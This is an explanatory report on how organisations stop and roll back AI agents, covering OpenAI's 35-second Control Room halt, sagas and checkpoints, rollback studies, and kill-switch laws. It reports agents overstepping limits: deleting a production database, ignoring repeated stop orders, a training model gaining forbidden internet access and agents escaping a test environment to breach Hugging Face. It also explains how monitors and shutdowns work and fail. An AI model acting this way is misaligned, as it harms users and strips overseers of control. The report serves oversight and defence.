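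Even if everyone meets both limits, a model could keep running for an hour. That delay is reasonable for a slow intrusion but too long to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

Monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI told The Register it won't pass this cost on to customers. A company that runs a few office agents could monitor them much more cheaply by checking a log of their tool calls, which is far smaller than a record of the model's activity at every token.

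The procedure failed about a month later. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* ("OpenAI can now cut off any experiment with its models in 35 seconds") adds that staff were confused about whether to stop it.

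Unauthorised internet access looks like the kind of violation the August rule was written for. If the rule applied, the team should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach, and it missed that limit by around two hours. A written duty to pause evidently isn't enough when people are unsure who should decide.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September propose that a priority alert should page someone and automatically pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That person then decides whether to let the run resume, and can take as long as they need.

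### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the system as part of the company's wider safeguards. It cuts the link to the model, the last of the six levers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

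1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a job ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room its ID. The engines then refuse all further requests from that job.

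OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their jobs, and that code varies between teams and changes often. A bug in one experiment could break a stop that relied on it. All research jobs have to go through the engines, and there are far fewer engines to maintain. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

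The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again, so a job can keep running after its permission is withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it works again. This is the right choice for research, where the worst result is some idle hardware. In a hospital or an online shop, a fault in the stop system would halt every agent at once, some of them halfway through a task. These organisations need safe stopping points before they set the system to fail closed.

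The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. The stop also doesn't cover tool calls the model has already made. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the furniture shop's agent had been running under Control Room, the bookkeeper's stop would have prevented most of the remaining payments, but the £8,000 would still have gone out at 4 p.m.

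Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. The company has other ways to withdraw the models that customers use, but has not said how long those take. It also has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed a false alarm, so it is hard to judge how well the system works in practice.

In addition to a fast halt, OpenAI restricts network access in advance. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now takes place with no live internet access. This makes the remaining 35-second delay less dangerous because the model can reach much less in that time.

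Sometimes it makes more sense to stop a model everywhere than to stop one run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI restored limited access only after adding new tests, monitoring of whole runs, and more ways for users to see and control what the model was doing.

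### Commercial switches and the problem of detection

Most organisations will buy a stop mechanism rather than build one. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software that can cut a computer off from the network. A customer's security staff choose the computer in a web console, and the software on it then blocks every connection except the one to CrowdStrike and any the customer has exempted. Staff can still examine the computer remotely while it is isolated.

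CrowdStrike developed this for computers that hackers had broken into, but it works equally well on a computer with a misbehaving agent. Yue would not have had to run to her Mac mini if it had had the software and a colleague had been watching the console. It can't stop an agent that runs in another company's cloud or reverse payments that a bank has already accepted.

The main objection to such products is that detecting a harmful action is harder than stopping the agent. A stop switch only helps if somebody knows to press it, and an agent's worst actions can look like ordinary work. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a valid token and a normal request, so security software that looks for intruders would have been unlikely to raise an alarm.

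The Hugging Face incident supports this objection. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert at the point around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a clumsy stop would have been fast enough. The replay is a generous test, though, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and already knew what had happened.

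Other cases went wrong after somebody had noticed:

| Case | Time until a person knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Unknown, but she was objecting by 6:01 p.m. | Three orders to stop failed, and she had to reach the computer |
| OpenAI's September training run | About 18 minutes | The run continued for two and a half hours |
| PocketOS | Ten minutes at most | There was nothing left to stop, because the deletion took nine seconds |

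So the objection holds for subtle misbehaviour, where the agent's actions look normal and nobody has a reason to intervene. But if it implies that stopping an agent is a solved problem, it's wrong. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed, even though OpenAI has far more money and expertise than most companies that use agents.

Stopping an agent is also an easier problem to work on than detecting misbehaviour. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a stop order halts a harmless test agent and how long it takes, but nobody can list in advance every kind of misbehaviour a monitor should detect. Better detection wouldn't have helped Yue, who was already watching the agent delete her email.

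## Restoring the earlier state

Stopping an agent leaves its finished work in place, so someone still has to deal with the files it changed and the messages it sent. Engineers mostly do this with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the earlier state, and sagas, which pair each step of a long job with a compensating step.

### How a saga works

Long database transactions hold on to data for so long that shorter transactions have to wait. To fix this, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every small transaction completes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, explains that the compensating steps run in reverse order.

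Suppose an agent has to move a training course to a new date:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a room for the new date | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Change the date in the staff calendar | Put the old date back |
| 3 | Email the 30 participants | Send a correction |
| 4 | Book the trainer | Cancel the booking |

The trainer is busy, so step 4 fails. The saga then undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, because later steps often rely on earlier ones. It sends the correction, restores the old date and cancels the room. If it cancelled the room first, the calendar would briefly list a room that was no longer reserved.

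The outcome is still poor. Thirty people have received two contradictory emails, and one recipient may have bought a non-refundable train ticket before the second arrived. The agent should have booked the trainer third and sent the emails last. Then, if the trainer had been busy, the agent would only have had to cancel the room and edit the calendar, and no participant would have heard about the change.

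The irreversible step should therefore come after every other step that might fail. If the mail service breaks down after 12 of the 30 emails, it makes more sense to send the other 18 than to undo the move, but this requires a record of who already got one. When a job has two irreversible steps, such as an email and a bank transfer, no order makes both safe. The one more likely to fail should usually go first, because if it fails without having any effect, the saga can still undo the earlier steps.

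The harness can keep outgoing messages as drafts until every other step has succeeded, since nobody can put an agent's steps in a safe order beforehand. It can also refuse to run a step until it has stored the compensating step and the details needed to run it, such as the reservation number. *Always-On Agents* describes SagaLLM, a system by Chang and Geng that applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out and uses separate agents to validate the work.

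A checkpoint doesn't need a compensating step for each action, but it only covers state that the organisation can copy and write back. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, left both techniques out of its main comparison because it couldn't take a snapshot of a remote payment service and its agents had no compensating steps registered in advance. Many real agents face the same limitations.

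### A restored agent may pay twice

Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's conversation removes its memory of what it did after that point. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, the bank's records will still show the payment, but the agent will see the invoice as unpaid and may well pay it again.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of restoring an agent to an earlier state, using a simulated bank. They returned the agent to a checkpoint from just before a completed transfer, and it made the transfer again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, it never repeated the transfer. The bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the agent made up a new number after each restore, so the bank treated the second transfer as new.

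Ordinary programs don't usually have this problem because they send the same request when they retry, whereas a language model writes its request again each time. Even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, rounding differences in the hardware can change the result. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with repeated or leftover tool effects in all of them. They found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

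The harness can prevent most duplicates if it keeps its own record of outside effects:

1. Before the call, the harness creates a request identifier and records it with the tool, the arguments and the word "started".
2. It sends the identifier along with the request.
3. If the service has already handled that identifier, it returns the earlier result and does nothing else.
4. The harness adds the result to its record.
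5. After a restore, the harness checks the record before it runs any call with outside effects. If it finds a result, it gives the agent that result. If it finds only "started", it asks the service what happened.

The record must be stored outside whatever the checkpoint restores, or the restore will erase it. So must the list of used approvals, because a restored agent may still hold a single-use approval that it has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that kept its own list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

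Step 5 also requires recognising the same payment when the agent words it differently. Sah and colleagues computed the identifier from the task, the tool and the arguments. This works if the agent repeats the call exactly, but changing the payment note produces a new identifier, and two intended payments with identical details get the same one. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare the new call with the recorded one. It would return the old result if the calls mean the same thing, and hold the new call if, for example, the recipient has changed. They hadn't built this when they published, and the model could get the comparison wrong. For payments, the supplier's invoice number is probably a better basis for the identifier, because the agent doesn't generate it.

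*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes an existing system, Crab, that gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

### When a confirmation gets lost

An agent can also create duplicates without any restore, if a dropped connection loses the confirmation of a change and the agent tries again. Sah and colleagues simulated this in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they had completed without the fault. Simply trying again caused a duplicate in 53.3% of runs.

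Adding request identifiers raised the recovery rate from just 21.5% to 33.2% with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, because only three of the 12 simulated services checked them. When the researchers made all 12 services check them, the rate rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates. An organisation that adds identifiers to its agent's calls should find out which services check them.

The best method also depends on when the fault occurs. The table shows the commercial models' recovery rates on four multi-part workflows, again counting only cases in which the agent succeeded without a fault.

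| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with an identifier | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the service first, then try again if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Checking first is the best general habit here, but it rarely helped the agent recover from a half-finished change. All the successes in the middle column came from one workflow, in which the agent could see that a new version of a program was already running and only had to send users to it. In another workflow, the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind, and Git, the version-control system, could not continue until somebody removed it. The agent needed a way to repair the state, and checking didn't provide one.

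These services were simulated, each run had a single fault, and 12 workflows are too few to give reliable rates for real businesses. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent's success rate on trouble-free tasks is a poor predictor of how well it handles a fault. It also shows that much of the remedy depends on the service.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent rewrites the refund paragraph of a shop's policy at 10 a.m., and a colleague corrects the delivery paragraph at 11. At noon the manager notices that the refund paragraph is wrong and restores the copy from 9:59, which removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's correction.

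Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's change to a file. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify the agent's changes, then removes only those.

| After the agent's edit | Whole saved copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
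|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In a fourth scenario, the harness couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it never ran the agent's edit. Four scenarios, three methods and four test files make 48 observations. The four files differed only in their characters and line endings and always gave the same result as each other, so the 48 observations are closer to 12 separate findings.

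In the cases marked "leaves the file alone" in the table, the agent's mistake remains and a person has to fix it, which is better than losing work without anyone noticing. A merge can also succeed and still produce a bad document. If the colleague had written "see the 60-day refund period above", removing the agent's edit would leave a reference to something that no longer exists.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran 16 scenarios, each with two test files, using six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database engine. Several undo methods that sound exact turned out to be inexact.

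- **Undoing a Git commit.** A commit is a saved set of changes, and the usual undo moves the project back by one. This worked for an ordinary commit. With a pending merge, the exception mentioned earlier, the undo lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had since added a commit, going back by one removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.
- **Dropping a new table.** An agent creates a database table, and the undo deletes it. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table that hadn't existed before. This residue is harmless, but the undo wasn't exact.
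- **Dropping a table that someone has used.** If a colleague had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then matched its original state perfectly.
- **Rolling back an update.** The tool made each update permanent before it reported back, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

The third case matters most when testing recovery. A test that only compares the database with its starting state would pass, even though the colleague had lost data. A useful test also checks that later work is still there.

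A simple check prevented the losses. The software undid the agent's commit only if it was still the latest. For the price update, it used a conditional reversal that changed the price back to £20 only if it was still £25. If someone had since set the price to £30, the software left it alone.

The researchers chose the scenarios to test particular claims, so the results show how these tools can fail but not how often they do. They also made the later edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens when someone saves a file during the rollback.

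Whether a familiar undo works can depend on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting buttons. An agent that closes a tab containing a half-written message may destroy the draft.

### An undo agent for cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One detects the fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair, and one undoes failed repairs. The system scores how badly the service is doing:

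severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* set how much each item counts. Each repair attempt is a transaction:

1. STRATUS records the current state and lets only one agent make changes.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest.

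In one example, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, a good upgrade raises severity to 22 before lowering it to 11. Judging the attempt only at the end lets the good upgrade finish.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher at the end of a transaction than at the start, because every transaction either ends no worse than it began or returns to where it began. The proof assumes that the undo is exact, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems. The guarantee also covers only what the other agents can observe between transactions, so customers who use the service while severity is at 30 still get the bad version.

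The score could also miss some damage, because an action such as deleting last year's invoices might not trigger any alerts. STRATUS partly guards against this by rejecting commands it can't undo or replacing them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But its rules may not cover every destructive command.

The researchers tested three versions on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs imitation cloud services and breaks them. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

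| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Tries again from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes |
| Undoes the last attempt, then tries again | 9 of 13 | 14 minutes |

So retrying helped very little until the system undid the changes from each failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and a newer model would probably solve more of them on its first attempt, so undo would help less.

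On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight problems, it relied on the benchmark's faults disappearing when the failing programs restarted. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's rollback among practices supported mainly by evidence from software repositories and test systems. The results support undoing a failed repair in production before trying another, but they don't show how often the undo would exactly restore a live system's earlier state.

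### Rewinding the agent and its files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's conversation and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it requests a list of checkpoints, picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

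They tried this on 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden list of requirements, and after each submission the agent learns the first requirement it failed. The table shows results for GPT-5.4.

| What happens after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| The task restarts from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| Files and conversation go back, and the agent keeps its note | 87.8% |
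| The conversation goes back with a note, but the files don't | 43.9% |
| The files go back with a note, but the conversation doesn't | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation go back, without a note | 51.2% |

Resetting only the conversation did much worse than never rewinding. The agent's history then described files that had since changed. The same kind of mismatch leads a restored agent to pay an invoice twice.

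One task shows why going back part of the way can work better than starting again. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately broken files that it had to leave untouched. A wrong setting made the catalogue tool overwrite those six files. An agent that carried on tried to recreate them but couldn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it failed 26 attempts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and completed the task.

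Zhuang and colleagues also tried a small safety model that could block any action before it ran. With GPT-5.4, this cut the completion rate from 62.2% to 34.1%. A better safety model might reduce the rate less, but in a workspace where almost everything is recoverable, undoing mistakes looks far more useful than trying to block them all.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log, so it doesn't resend their requests. But it can't unsend an email the agent sent after the checkpoint, and the agent may send it again unless the first one is mentioned in its note. Even within the workspace, AgentRewind skips files that hold secrets, and if the workspace is a Git project, the project's history stays as the agent left it.

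The benchmark gives good evidence about coding work in a contained folder but much weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where no checker reports the agent's first mistake.

### Keeping the lessons of a failed attempt

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on deciding when to go back and what to remember. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to approve it. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, more often when the work seems to be going badly. If it approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible.

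The system then keeps the general facts the agent has learned, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, but takes the current situation only from the restored checkpoint. For example, "The key is in the kitchen drawer" may still be useful after a rollback, but "I have the key" is now false because the rollback put the key back.

One experiment tested rollback and lessons, separately and together, using the model DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. An agent with no recovery method completed 67.9% of tasks. Rollback without lessons gave 69.4%, lessons without rollback 70.5%, and both together 76.8%. Across three benchmarks and three models, the full system beat the strongest alternative's average by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points. It lost one of the nine individual comparisons, to a method that uses only reflection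 on mistakes.

Two of the benchmarks are simulated worlds that software can reset perfectly, and the third is mostly questions that the agent answers using tools. They can test whether an agent uses a second attempt well, but not whether a company could restore its customer database, because no other people are working in those worlds and nothing is sent to anyone outside them.

### A rollback that a person can order

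In all three systems, software decides when to restore an earlier state. AgentRewind leaves the decision to the agent, Yu and colleagues add a reviewer, and STRATUS follows a fixed rule. The experiments measure whether rollback helps the agent finish its task. None of them tests whether a person can order a rollback that the agent hasn't asked for.

An agent may have no reason to ask for a rewind. In the login example, it deletes the old snapshots and creates a fresh database. If the login then works, the task has succeeded by the agent's standards, so it wouldn't rewind, even though the engineer badly wants the old database back. The agent's judgment of whether recovery is possible isn't reliable either, as the Replit case showed.

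A person could use these restore mechanisms just as well. AgentRewind restores files with ordinary version-control commands, and STRATUS's undo agent works back through its list mechanically. The organisation would need to give someone a control that triggers the restore, and store the checkpoints where the agent's credential doesn't allow it to change them.

Zheng and colleagues list LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's ADK as existing tools that let an operator rewind an agent. Google warns in its documentation that rewinding doesn't undo effects outside the agent. One Cursor user reported that undoing one agent's work also reverted other agents' changes, the same problem the colleague had in the file experiment.

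A person who orders a rollback on a shared system can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Stop the agent and anything it started, so that nothing changes during the restore.
2. Save the current state, bad as it is.
3. List the agent's outside effects since the checkpoint, using the harness's receipts and the outside services' own records.
4. Restore the checkpoint to a separate copy and compare it with the live system.
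5. Carry over the work that other people have done since, then switch to the restored version.
6. Compensate for the outside effects, normally starting with the latest.
7. Restart the agent only with a record of what has already happened.

Step 2 is easy to forget when everyone is in a hurry to undo the damage. It makes the rollback reversible, so if the restore erases a colleague's afternoon of work, somebody can still retrieve it. In an emergency, such as when a shop can't take orders, it may be right to restore the earlier state first and carry over the later work afterwards, but only if someone has saved that work before the restore.

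Nobody seems to have measured how well people can restore an earlier state after an agent has acted. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure recovery, and that they have no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent. Database administrators have long set targets for how much recent work a recovery may lose and how long it may take. An organisation can set both targets for its agents. It should measure recovery time from the moment a person gives the order, because finding someone with the right password can take much longer than the restore itself.

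## What guidance and law require, and how to test the pathway

Most official advice on stopping and reversing agents is voluntary. The main legal duty, in the EU's AI Act, covers only certain uses of AI. The best-known American bill is about switching off a developer's model, not halting one customer's agent. An organisation that runs an agent therefore has to write most of its own rules and test them itself.

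### What the six agencies ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It still covers dangerous actions at length because an agent given a harmless task can end up taking one, as the agent in the login example did.

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. This rules out an agent that asks for approval only when it judges that it should. It is less clear how the rule applies to a separate classifier, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode. An organisation could reasonably comply by listing the actions that always need human approval and letting the classifier decide on the rest.

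Any high-impact action needs approval beforehand. The agencies' examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Taken literally, the last example would require approval for almost every web request, so an organisation will probably want to require approval only for destinations that aren't on an approved list.

The guidance recommends that a person review any request to delete logs, and one of its scenarios shows why. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. The agencies also recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. This is the stronger protection, since nobody has to recognise the harmful part of an ordinary-looking request.

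The agencies advise that, until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility, resilience and containment ahead of efficiency. This means accepting costs such as a week of extra storage for deleted files.

### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The NCSC, one of the six agencies, published further advice on 20 August. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

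Some of the advice would have helped Summer Yue, whose agent lost her instruction when the software condensed a long conversation. The NCSC warns of this and suggests repeating critical instructions, but tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. It recommends naming the people or groups responsible for an agent's activity. Organisations may also want to run early experiments during office hours and let agents work overnight only after the controls have proved effective.

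The NCSC also encourages organisations to label their agents' outgoing traffic so that outsiders can tell whose agent it is. This could help an organisation notice a problem sooner, because the owner of a website that its agent is overloading would know whom to contact.

Neither document is binding by itself. The six agencies describe their document as general material, not legal advice, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the NCSC's post. A contract or a regulator could still make either one compulsory for a particular organisation.

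### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is binding law, but it applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

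In the earlier billing example, a button that let the agent finish with the current customer would fit the words "safe state" better than one that stopped it immediately. The article is less helpful on recovery. It covers reversing an output, such as a decision to reject a loan, but that is different from restoring a deleted database, and the article doesn't mention backups.

A system's classification depends mainly on its use. The Act lists areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and also covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a coding agent that can delete a company's live database usually wouldn't be, however much damage it could do. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to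 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Which dates apply depends on the outcome of that proposal, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

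### Stopping one agent and shutting down a model

Politicians use "kill switch" to mean a developer shutting down a whole model. This is much broader than the stop controls described so far, which let a company halt its own agent and affect one task. Shutting down a model halts every agent that depends on it, including thousands that were working properly.

A shutdown, like cutting one company's link to the model, doesn't cancel bank orders or scripts already under way. It makes most sense when the model itself is the problem, for instance when it is attacking other companies' systems and no single customer can stop it.

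The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with this larger kind of stop. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system.

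The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government wouldn't get direct access to the company's servers. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

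Some of the bill's details would suit a much smaller stop procedure. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, so that the shutdown can be reversed and investigators can find out what happened. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary hasn't answered within five days, the request fails and the system stays off.

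The bill is vaguer about speed. The company must preserve the evidence, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable", and the bill sets no limit in minutes or hours for the shutdown. The company must maintain the ability to shut down, but the bill doesn't itself require a rehearsal.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment.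 But the bill might still not apply, because the model was unreleased.

### Where the American bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

The AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism, but its Senate sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, says the companies would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected. Fast-tracking needed every senator's consent, so the objection blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later, according to IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

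The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, comes closest to the ordinary problem of controlling an agent. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions fall within accepted uses, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The institute's guidelines are normally voluntary for private companies, so even if the bill passed, it might not oblige a business to install a stop control.

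### Britain's rejected switch

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down datacentres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that datacentre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, which the American bill doesn't require. Operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for similar powers.

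The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office telling the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to control an American model, but a weaker one against Sobel's version, which also covers datacentres in Britain. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, the campaign group behind that amendment, gives the example of criminals using a British datacentre to launch cyber attacks.

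On 19 October the UK government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

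### Is a compulsory shutdown worth having?

Supporters argue that AI now acts as well as answers questions, so someone must be able to stop it in an emergency. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told IT Pro that a legal requirement would replace vendors' assurances with controls customers can verify.

Critics doubt that it would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that a shutdown could disrupt many businesses overnight.

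Barlet's objection mainly concerns who may order a shutdown and when. It is much weaker against a duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, because the mechanism causes no disruption until someone uses it. Thierer's point about minimum standards applies to that duty, but companies aren't reliably doing better without such a requirement. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, even though the company had strong reasons to want it to work. A law requiring regular tests would address that failure more directly than one requiring only that the switch exist.

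Most organisations have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The 79% also includes both organisations with no way to stop an agent and those that have one but haven't tested it. An afternoon's drill would be enough for the latter to test theirs.

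### Turning the requirements into a procedure

Suppose a theatre has an agent that manages ticket bookings. The theatre and all the figures that follow are invented.

The first step is to list what the agent can do, based on its credentials and not its job description. The theatre should review this list regularly. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and an attacker later uses those permissions to approve payments.

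| Power | Point of no return | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move a booking | When the customer makes plans around the new date | The agent acts alone, but 60 moves within ten minutes trigger an alert |
| Refund a ticket | Midnight, when the payment company sends the money | The agent acts alone up to £100, and never after 11:30 p.m. |
| Email customers | As soon as the mail service sends the message | A person approves any message to more than 20 people |
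| Delete old bookings | Seven days after deletion | A person approves every deletion |

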